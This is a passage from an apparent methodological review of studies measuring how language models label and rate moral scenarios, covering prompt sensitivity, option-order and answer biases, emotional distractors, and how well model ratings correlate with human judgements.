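A model's stated reasons may sound good but have little connection to its verdict. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Other language models then sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people, and each model's stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next. Kasat and colleagues conclude that training has taught models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way.

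The uniform style of the justifications is a good reason not to treat an eloquent one as evidence that a label is right. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is empty, since two responses can both appeal to universal principles but weigh quite different facts. Kasat and colleagues also report that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice in a dilemma at almost any stage. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated.

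In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral questions in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. The highest-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of answers.

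Huang and colleagues interpret these switches between theories as deliberation that draws on several of them. The switches may be only small changes in emphasis, because the leading theory at each step averaged 24 to 29 points, where an even split would give 20. The prompt also told the models to consider several perspectives at the third step. The automatic scorer rated most switches as lacking an explicit justification, but human annotators called the switches they reviewed logically justified in 94% of 90 judgements. In a related experiment with six OpenAI models, restricting the step-by-step reasoning to one theory lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%, so drawing on several theories seems to help models reach the expected label.

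Researchers also disagree about the broader claim that models reason badly about morality. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examined what it considers the most substantial test so far and reached a much more optimistic conclusion.

### Asking for explanations

Asking a model to explain its label might improve the label, even if the explanation doesn't reveal why the model chose it. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the task of detecting *moralizations*, which use a moral value to support a demand. For example, someone might say that we should stop eating meat because it causes animals to suffer. A report that researchers have collected data on child poverty uses similar words but makes no demand, so it doesn't count. All 11,503 short German passages in the corpus contain at least one word from a list of morally loaded terms, so a model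 that relies on such words will mark far too many passages as moralizations.

Becker and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, seven versions of the prompt. Three of these had a counterpart that also required the model to spell out its reasoning. Averaged over the five models, the F1 scores, which here give equal weight to moralizations and other passages, hardly differ:

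| Prompt | Without explanation step | With explanation step |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.713 | 0.718 |
| Step-by-step instructions and ten examples | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Full annotation manual | 0.691 | 0.697 |

The averages include both gains and losses. With step-by-step instructions, the explanation step raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 0.06 and lowered Mistral Small's by 0.04. All the prompts already asked for a short rationale, so the comparison is between brief and fuller explanations.

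Explanations made the models agree more with one another but did not, on average, improve their labels. A researcher without human labels might mistake the greater agreement for improvement. Models that write out similar reasoning can converge on the same wrong answer.

The errors suggest that models may rely on moral vocabulary. They often labeled passages as moralizations when words such as "duty" or "responsibility" were used neutrally or in a quotation. In a sample of 150 passages, models found moralizations in 59%, while human experts found them in 38%. Becker and colleagues also report that 90% of the passages that nearly all people and models called moralizations were dense with moral words, compared with 25% of those that nearly all rejected. This second comparison is weak evidence that models rely on vocabulary, because people and models gave the same answers in those cases. The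 neutral passages that models mislabeled are better evidence, because they contain moral words but are not moralizations.

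## Experiments that change the prompt or the context

If a model relies on surface cues such as moral vocabulary, rewording a scenario may change its label even though the facts stay the same. To test this, researchers can take a set of scenarios, change something that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options, and count how many labels change. The share that changes is the *flip rate*, and a high flip rate suggests *prompt sensitivity*.

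This design needs no ground truth, so it works even for scenarios on which people disagree. But a low flip rate, like high repeatability, doesn't show that the labels are correct.

A model's answers vary between runs of the same prompt, so some labels would change even without a rewording. Suppose a model calls a scenario immoral in 90% of runs. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If a rewording lowers the 90% to 70%, a run of the original and a run of the rewording will disagree 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Only the excess over 18% is evidence that the rewording had an effect, so researchers need to run the original prompt more than once.

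### MoralChoice

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario offers two actions, and the model picks one. The researchers put every scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three phrasings of the question with both orders of the two actions. They sampled five answers per form for clear scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones.

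They summarised the answers with four measures:

- *Action likelihood* is the probability that a model chooses an action under one question form, estimated as its share of the sampled answers.
- *Marginal action likelihood* is the average of those probabilities over all six forms.
- *Entropy* measures uncertainty. It multiplies each action's probability by the logarithm of that probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (an even split).
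- *Question-form consistency* is 1 minus the average divergence between the probabilities under each form and the overall average. It equals 1 if the form makes no difference.

If a model chooses an action 90% of the time when it comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second, its marginal action likelihood is 50%. The entropy of that average is 1, so the model looks completely undecided, but it is fairly certain under each form, where the entropy is only 0.47. The remaining 0.53 comes from the differences between forms, so consistency is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. A model that chose at random under every form would have the same average and overall entropy, but a consistency of 1. The difference matters because a researcher can correct the first model's bias, while the second model has no preference to recover.

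Consistency scores also need to be compared with the score that random answers would get. With only five answers per form, a model that answered by coin toss would score about 0.86 instead of 1, because its share of each answer would vary between forms by chance. Scherrer and colleagues include a model that chooses at random in their charts.

Most models chose the action that people preferred in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. The exceptions among the clear scenarios often involved games or sports. In one, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck. Three small OpenAI models were certain under each form of the question but inconsistent across forms, as in the example above. GPT-4 and a few other large commercial models had clear preferences even in many ambiguous scenarios, splitting about 80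 to 20 between the two actions on average. These models are now obsolete, but the measures are still useful.

### Rewording the scenario

MoralChoice varied only the question, but Imbue's *The state of LLM ethical decision-making* describes an experiment from the same period in which researchers reworded the scenarios. With a specially designed prompt, GPT-3 labelled everyday ETHICS scenarios more accurately than the average human labeller. The researchers then made small changes that made innocent acts sound bad, or bad acts sound innocent, without really altering the meaning, and GPT-3 often mislabelled the new versions. In many cases larger models were more certain of the wrong answer. People made more errors overall, but often because they misread the scenario or clicked the wrong button.

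The researchers looked for wordings that would cause GPT-3 to make mistakes, so these failures show that the weakness existed but not how common it was. In a later update, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues at Imbue gave the reworded scenarios to GPT-4, which got most of them right. One failure concerned anatomy rather than ethics. GPT-4 answered that it was safe to poke someone an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is. Neither article gives error rates. The edited ETHICS pairs of Thomas and colleagues provide better evidence about newer models, whose accuracy fell only slightly on them.

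*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that also measured noise. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that ETHICS used, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Some rewrites made trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others retold the story from a different point of view. Four models then each chose one of five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was. On a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to the *system message*, the part of a prompt that holds general directions.

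| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Trivial edit | New point of view | Explanation first | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Trivial edits probably do change a few labels, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they have no effect beyond noise. They base this on the average flip rate of 7.5% being below the 8.3% in the noise column. But the noise column counts scenarios on which three runs were not unanimous, while the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of three. If a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only 12% of the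 time. When runs vary between two verdicts, the noise comparable to the flip rate is between one-third and two-thirds of the figure in the table, or roughly 3% to 6% on average. The effect is clear for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% is well above even the uncorrected noise figure.

Changing the point of view from "I" to "the main person" flipped 27.3% of verdicts, far more than any estimate of noise. Most of this effect must come from something other than grammatical person, because a version that kept the first person and only dropped the forum's jargon and conventions flipped 21.3%. Perhaps the models reproduce the forum's habits when they recognise its style.

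The researchers also say that changing the instructions matters more than any other change, but the evidence for this ranking is weaker. In the full collection, over half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The researchers drew the smaller sample with four verdicts equally common, so it contains a larger share of fragile cases. When they removed the instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, but another model had to convert the free-form advice into one of the five verdicts. Two people doing the same conversion agreed only 66% of the time, so some of those changes are probably conversion errors.

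No model was the most robust on every test. GPT-4.1 was the least affected by a new point of view but the most affected by moving the instructions. The last two columns use only 100 original posts, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, but the gap between 39% and 11% is too large to be due to chance.

### Irrelevant stories and added emotions

People's moral judgements may also depend on irrelevant circumstances. Some psychology experiments suggest that pleasant smells make people more helpful and lawnmower noise makes them less helpful, although critics dispute the experiments' validity. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in models. They placed short stories (ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant) before moral scenarios. A pleasant story might describe a picnic,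 and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. For MoralChoice, the word "Later" separated the story from the scenario.

The researchers calculated each option's probability from the model's output instead of sampling answers, which largely avoids noise between runs. Their results are therefore shifts in probability, not flip rates. If the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 65%, that is a shift of 30 points, but the right answer is still the most likely one.

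In the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the stories moved the probabilities by 10 to 21 points on average, depending on the model and the type of story. The largest average shift in the clear scenarios came from unpleasant stories, which lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by 29.7 points. For every model, unpleasant stories lowered this probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so neutral stories must have lowered Llama's by at least 20 points. Most of the shift in this very small model therefore seems to be due to the extra text rather than its unpleasantness.

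The results on Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi, are more relevant to labelling because the models judged someone else's conduct as good, acceptable or wrong. Gemma-3-4B was 48 points more likely to answer "wrong" after unpleasant stories than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after neutral stories, so the emotional content clearly mattered in this case. This supports Skorski and Landowska's practice of sending one text per query.

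The other small model was Qwen3-4B. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, consistently changed its answers least. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their results apply to larger models.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each of 4,678 contested situations from Reddit, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion. For example, the narrator felt either joy or remorse while "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter". Seven models then rated how acceptable the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7.

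The effect varied greatly between models. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. For GPT-5.1 the changes were +0.12 and −0.24, and for Gemini-3-Flash −0.12 and −0.17.

A second test used 1,008 claims from the justice part of ETHICS, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For instance, it is reasonable to expect dinner from a boyfriend because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotion, so the emotion should not have changed which pair was rated higher. With a negative emotion, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable pair higher in 20% of groups, and Qwen-3-8B in 19%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash did so in 3% to 4%, or about ten of the 252 groups. A few such reversals could come from ordinary variation in ratings when the two pairs have similar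 ratings.

Four people also rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their average was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people's ratings, unlike models' ratings, do not shift systematically with emotion, but four raters are too few to support that. One of them rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals, while the other three rated them 0.04 points higher on average. The raters also saw each situation three times and may have tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately. GPT-5.1's shifts are about as small as the people's, so the contrast between people and models holds mainly for the smaller models.

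### Option order, option labels and the answer "no"

A model can also choose an answer for reasons unrelated to the scenario. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) distinguishes *position bias*, a tendency to choose options in a certain place, from *selection bias*, a tendency to choose certain labels, such as "A" over "B".

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that a model's preference for one answer label can look like a moral preference. They re-examined a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that gave language models the Moral Machine task, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent decides who dies. In that study's data, some attributes appeared three times as often under one label as under the other. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour larger groups, pets and the elderly.

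Oh and Demberg balanced the data and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions swapped the options or renamed them from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and others changed only a separator or the closing words. They also wrote easy versions of the task, in which one option kills people and the other spares them.

| Model | Dilemmas: answers changed, "Case" labels | Dilemmas: answers changed, letter labels | Dilemmas: same answer to all 16 prompts | Easy cases: accuracy, "Case" labels | Easy cases: accuracy, letter labels |
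|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% | 99% | 94% |

The first two columns give the average share of answers that differed from those to the original prompt. The results for Mistral 7B show how such tests can identify the bias. Only 10% of its choices changed when the researchers swapped the labels but left the scenarios in place, compared with 78% when they swapped the scenarios instead. These results fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg describe, because a model that followed labels would also have changed its choice in the first test.

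Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understand the task but fail at moral reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the models are close to indifferent. Many of the dilemmas ask whether to save, say, two elderly men or an adult couple with a boy, and almost anything could sway a respondent with no strong view. At the temperature used (0.6), such a model would also change some answers between identical runs, and the table's figures include those changes. The result is a serious problem for anyone studying a model's values in dilemmas. It matters less for labelling clear-cut conduct, where the largest model was nearly always right with "Case" labels.

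Even so, that model answered all 16 prompts correctly in only 64.5% of the easy cases. Much of the loss came from one unusual format that listed option B before option A, where its accuracy fell to 79%. An unfamiliar layout can therefore cause errors even when the moral question is easy.

Yes-or-no questions avoid the ordering problem, but models can be biased towards one of the answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-making*, found that models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, and that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". This second bias makes the verdict depend on how the question is worded. A model that leans towards "no" is more likely to excuse someone who took cash from a lost wallet if asked whether the act was wrong, and more likely to condemn them if asked whether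 it was acceptable.

A researcher can detect this bias by asking both questions about every scenario. Suppose a model answers "yes, it was wrong" for 40% of scenarios and "yes, it was acceptable" for 45%. If acceptable and wrong are the only possibilities, the two percentages should add up to 100%. They add up to 85%, so the model must have answered "no" to both questions in at least 15% of scenarios, and the labels for those scenarios depend on which question is asked. Many labelling prompts ask only one of the two, often as a true-or-false field, so this bias could go unnoticed.

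A bias towards inaction is harder to correct, because people disagree about whether doing harm is morally different from allowing it. Reversing the question doesn't remove this bias. A researcher could describe the same outcome as the result of an act and then of an omission, but many people would say the two cases deserve different labels.

### Which changes are really irrelevant

The same difficulty affects the emotion experiments. One of Saim and Jiang's templates begins "Out of [emotion]". Disowning one's foster parents out of anger involves a different motive from doing it out of compassion, and most people think motives matter. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them although it is a positive one. Those exceptions make sense if the models treated the emotion as information about the narrator, since remorse suggests that the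 narrator recognises a wrong and relief may suggest that they expected to be caught. The reversals in the justice test are better evidence of error, because the same emotion was attached to the good and the bad claims.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat persuasive additions separately from trivial edits. When the narrator added that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, blame for the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. Other people's opinions are at least weak evidence about conduct. When the narrator instead insisted on having done nothing wrong, blame rose by 1.9 points, which is hard to explain as flattery of the user.

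Shaw and colleagues removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from an ordinary duty. But even mild stories can become relevant. In one case, Qwen3-4B's reasoning covered whether an earlier experience with an untidy roommate had put the person in a bad mood, and what someone in that mood would probably do. This is a poor way to decide what is right, although it is a reasonable way to predict behaviour. MoralChoice requires a choice of action, so some of the shift there may come from the model predicting what the person would do instead of judging what they should do.

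Deciding what should count as irrelevant is therefore partly a moral judgement. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that choosing which cognitive biases to remove from a model is an ethical decision. For labelling, that decision should follow from the purpose of the labels. Formatting and option order should never affect the label. Whether a narrator's remorse should affect it depends on whether the label is meant to describe the act or the person, which the prompt should specify.

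### Remedies

Telling a model to disregard the context does not work reliably. When Shaw and colleagues tried this, the effect of the stories grew for Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering did not help much either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their smaller sample to four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and still found a flip rate of 19.4%.

In principle, averaging over prompts works better when their biases point in opposite directions. Asking a question with the options in both orders cancels a position bias, and asking both whether an act was wrong and whether it was acceptable cancels a bias towards "no". For other errors, the benefit depends on how often the prompts fail on the same scenarios. If three prompts are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority answer will be right 94% of the time. If they all fail on the same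 scenarios, it will be right only 85% of the time. Scherrer and colleagues averaged over question forms to measure preferences fairly, not to raise accuracy, so their study doesn't show how much averaging would improve accuracy.

*Structured prompts*, which give the model a line of reasoning to follow, have improved accuracy in experiments. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested 12 open models on four sets of moral questions, including the ETHICS items on duties and excuses. The table shows the average improvement in accuracy over a prompt that asked only for a label.

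| Prompt | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reason freely, then give a label | 3.6% |
| Apply a list of basic human values and the ethics of care | 3.7% |
| Start from fundamental truths and derive the answer | 7.3% |

The researchers chose the last two prompts because those prompts had scored best in trials with two of the 12 models on the same datasets, so the gains may be slightly inflated. The choice of theory seems to matter little. Average scores in those trials ranged only from 59% to 63% across 32 combinations of a value system and an ethical theory. The gains also may not extend to stronger models, since Thomas and colleagues found that elaborate prompts often lowered accuracy on everyday scenarios.

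These gains are also in accuracy, not stability. A structured prompt could raise the average score and still leave the labels dependent on the order of the options. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the judgements as more consistent, but did not measure whether rewording changed the labels.

A more modest approach is to find the fragile labels and have people check them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that variation between identical runs predicts which verdicts will flip when the text changes. Where a model's runs were nearly unanimous, the predicted flip rate was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. Where the runs split about 65 to 35 between two verdicts, the predicted rate was 35% to 55%. Repeated runs can help researchers decide which labels to review first. But many nearly unanimous labels would still change under a different wording, so researchers should vary the prompt as well.

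## Experiments with numerical moral ratings

Researchers often ask a model for a number when they want to know how wrong an act is. This is more demanding than asking whether the act is wrong, because the ratings must put acts in the right order and space them sensibly, so that the step from 1 to 2 means about as much as the step from 4 to 5. The scale must also stay consistent, so that a 3 means the same thing for every scenario and in every run. People struggle with this too, as the 2022 check of the Jiminy Cricket severity labels showed.

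### A scale learned from comparisons

For the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models only on rankings. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded pairs that caused substantial disagreement. The researchers did not collect numerical ratings, partly because utility has no natural zero or unit, so adding 10 to every score or doubling them all leaves the preferences unchanged. They also expected that a coarse scale would not separate scenarios that were about equally good.

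The trained model is a function U that gives each scenario a score. For every pair in which people found s₁ more pleasant than s₂, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first scenario is the more pleasant one. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If s₁ is 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Because the formula uses only differences, training does not fix the zero point of the scale.

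RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs correctly and 62.9% of the Hard Test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Some of its scores were absurd. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. By the formula above, these scores imply 98% confidence that winning $100,000 is more pleasant than winning $101,101. The model also scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

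Another failure is more debatable. The function scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, although the cup contains the same amount. But a person who calls the cup half empty may well be less content, and the function was meant to predict contentment. Its scores are therefore not moral ratings, since keeping the cash from a lost wallet could be very pleasant for the finder even though it is wrong.

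### Correlation with average human ratings

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), after giving it another 16 as examples. The 464 scenarios came from five published studies and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95, and at more than 0.93 with the averages of each gender and age group they checked.

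The researchers cautioned that this result was an anecdote. They suggested that moral scenarios may be unusually easy for a language model because people's judgements depend heavily on obvious features, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse on scenarios where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

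A model can also reach a correlation this high without being able to grade severity. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, collected new human ratings for 30 of the scenarios. The average rating was between 2.4 and 3.4 for 16 of them and between −3.5 and −1.9 for the other 14. A program that answered 1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one would correlate with those averages at 0.99. The four models they tested had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, which on these items is evidence of little more than an ability to tell good acts from bad ones.

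### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

Schröder and colleagues then changed the meaning of each of the 30 items while keeping most of the words. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the new versions, and ran every query ten times on each model. In the instructions, they warned that some behaviours would seem bizarre and asked for a rating anyway. The table shows average ratings for some of the items.

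| Original act → reworded act | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon → running on the course to win | −2.51 | 1.22 | −3.80 | −3.90 |
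| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 | 1.76 | 3.76 | 3.60 |

With the new wording, the correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.64 for Llama-3.1 70B. It was 0.61 for Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

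Part of this drop comes from the narrower range of people's ratings rather than from misreading. Their averages lie between −2 and 2 for 28 of the 30 reworded items, compared with one of the originals, and a narrower range makes a high correlation harder to reach. But GPT-4o-mini also overlooked changes in meaning. Its average rating moved by only 0.42 points per item, while people's moved by 2.20. People's average changed sign for eight items and was exactly zero for a ninth, while GPT-4o-mini's kept the same sign for all 30.

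The human averages are also an imperfect standard. People still approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them may have misread the sentence, as the model did. Individual ratings of the reworded items also varied widely, and an average near zero can mean that some people approved while others objected.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar wording instead of similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants. Their evidence is strong for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 but weaker for Llama and Centaur. Rewording the scenarios moved Llama's ratings by 1.18 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, not significantly higher than people's 0.54 once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.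 However, a further test found that rewording affected people and these two models differently.

All four models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. Newer models lost little accuracy on the edited ETHICS pairs of Thomas and colleagues, so current ones would probably notice that a shave is not an insult. But that test measured only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether current models would adjust a rating by the right amount.

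### What a correlation ignores

Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or height. If people rate five acts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for acceptability, and a model rates them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, because each model rating is half the human rating plus 2.5. But if a researcher counts every act rated above 3 as acceptable, two acts are acceptable by the human ratings and four by the model's.

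Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment, led by Matthew Grizzard, that compared the average moral ratings of 940 people with those of GPT-4o and the GPT-3.5 version that Dillion and colleagues had used. The models' ratings again correlated highly with people's, but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

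GPT-4o-mini had the same tendency on the original items of Schröder and colleagues, rating the good acts 3.7 on average and the bad ones −3.9, compared with people's 3.0 and −2.7. Averaging people's ratings accounts for some of this gap. If 80% of people rate an act −4 and the rest rate it 0, the human average is −3.2. A model that always answers −4 agrees with most people but is 0.8 points below the human average. As Dillion and colleagues point out, a language model can act as only a single participant, and one participant will often be more extreme than the average of a crowd. Averaging does not explain why neutral acts were also rated too high.

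Choices can be exaggerated in a similar way. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), versions of GPT-4 chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Their preferences mostly pointed in the same direction as people's but were often much stronger. On a scale from 0 (a feature makes no difference) to 1 (it always decides the choice), the preference for humans over animals was above 0.9 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for people. The preference for sparing those obeying the law was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 0.3 for people.

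### Clustering on a few values

In the Ohio State experiment, one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings took 57 different values. This is partly because an average over many people can fall anywhere between two points on the scale, while a single rating usually can't. The repeated scores are still a problem for anyone who needs to compare acts, since two acts with the same score can't be ranked.

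*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of order in newer models, using moral scenarios with pictures. It contains 8,444 images, most with several possible actions, and 21,977 actions in all. One image shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place. Accepting an opened bottle of water from the stranger is neutral, but pressuring someone to drink from one is harmful. Three people from the United States or Britain rated each action from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

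Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the actions one at a time. Park and colleagues then took pairs of actions from the same image whose average human ratings differed by at least one point, and checked whether each model's ratings put them in the same order. A tie earned half a point, so a model that gave every action the same rating would score 50%. The models scored 53% to 62%. One human rater scored 72% when compared with the average of the other two.

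The same models scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on NDCG, a common ranking measure. NDCG adds up the human ratings of the highest-ranked actions, giving less weight to those further down, and divides by the best possible total. Even a poor ranking can score high when the list is short. If an image has three actions that people rated 5, 4 and 2, a model that ranks them in reverse order still scores 0.82 under the standard formula.

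The raw ratings were no better. Depending on the model and prompt, they missed the human average by 1.16 to 1.63 points on a scale that spans only four points. More than a third of the human averages round to 4. If the test items resemble the whole collection, a program that always answered 4 would miss by only about 0.9 points, less than any of the models.

The pictures account for some of the difficulty, since raters said that the image influenced their judgement of 82% of the actions. However, even when raters had relied on the text alone for both actions in a pair, four small open models ordered only 58% to 61% of pairs correctly. The margins of error are about nine points, so the models could still have a modest advantage on text.

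Ratings clustered more when the models were asked to reason first. The share of ratings that fell on a model's two most common values rose from 63% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 67% to 83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on the pairs that were not tied stayed about the same, but more ties can lower the total score even when that accuracy doesn't change. A model that is right on 65% of the pairs it rates differently scores 62% if it ties a fifth of all pairs, but 57.5% if it ties half of them.

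### Repeated scoring and the direction of the scale

Ratings also vary between runs, especially in older models. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 a standard psychological test 50 times each. The test involves rating moral arguments from −4 to 4, such as arguments for and against workers who took action against their company. ChatGPT 3.5's ratings of one argument in the workers' favour averaged −0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.98, so a single run could easily have come out on either side of zero. ChatGPT 4.0's ratings of the same argument varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.17.

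GPT-4o-mini's ratings were far more consistent in the rewording experiment. Their standard deviation over ten runs was 0.6 or less for 59 of the 60 items. The exception, giving someone a coat when it was cold, had an average rating of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 2.47. The model may have reversed the scale in one run, since nine ratings of about 3.8 and one of −4 would produce these figures.

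Such reversals are a reason to vary the scale. Schröder and colleagues used only a scale from −4 to 4, and Park and colleagues only one from 1 to 5, with high numbers always meaning good, so their results can't show whether a model would give equivalent ratings on a longer or reversed scale. A researcher could check the reversed case by asking how acceptable each act is and, in a fresh session, how unacceptable it is. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two answers should add up to 6. If a model answers 4 and 3, it may be biased towards high numbers, and subtracting half a point from each answer would correct for this. The scenario's wording needs the same kind of check, because Saim and Jiang found that adding an emotion could move a small model's average by more than a point.

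### Remedies

The easiest way to correct a model's ratings is to rate some acts by hand and fit a line that converts the model's ratings to the human ones. In the five-act example, doubling the model's ratings and subtracting 5 reproduces the human ratings exactly. This corrects the level and spacing of the ratings as long as the same line holds for new scenarios. It cannot separate acts that the model rated the same, and it would not have helped with GPT-4o-mini's rating of the shaved beard, which was based on a misreading of what happened.

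Asking a model which of two acts is worse avoids the rating scale, which removes ties and the need to interpret what a 3 means. *MM-SCALE* makes a good case for checking how models order actions, but it does not test this method, since its models were never shown two actions side by side. Comparing every pair among 100 scenarios takes 4,950 queries, or twice that if each pair appears in both orders to cancel position bias. The answers can also contradict one another, with A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A. Fitting scores with the ETHICS loss would smooth out such contradictions. Even a perfect ranking does not show where acceptable conduct begins, because a list of ten crimes and a list of ten favours both have a best and a worst item. Including a few acts with known human ratings would supply reference points.

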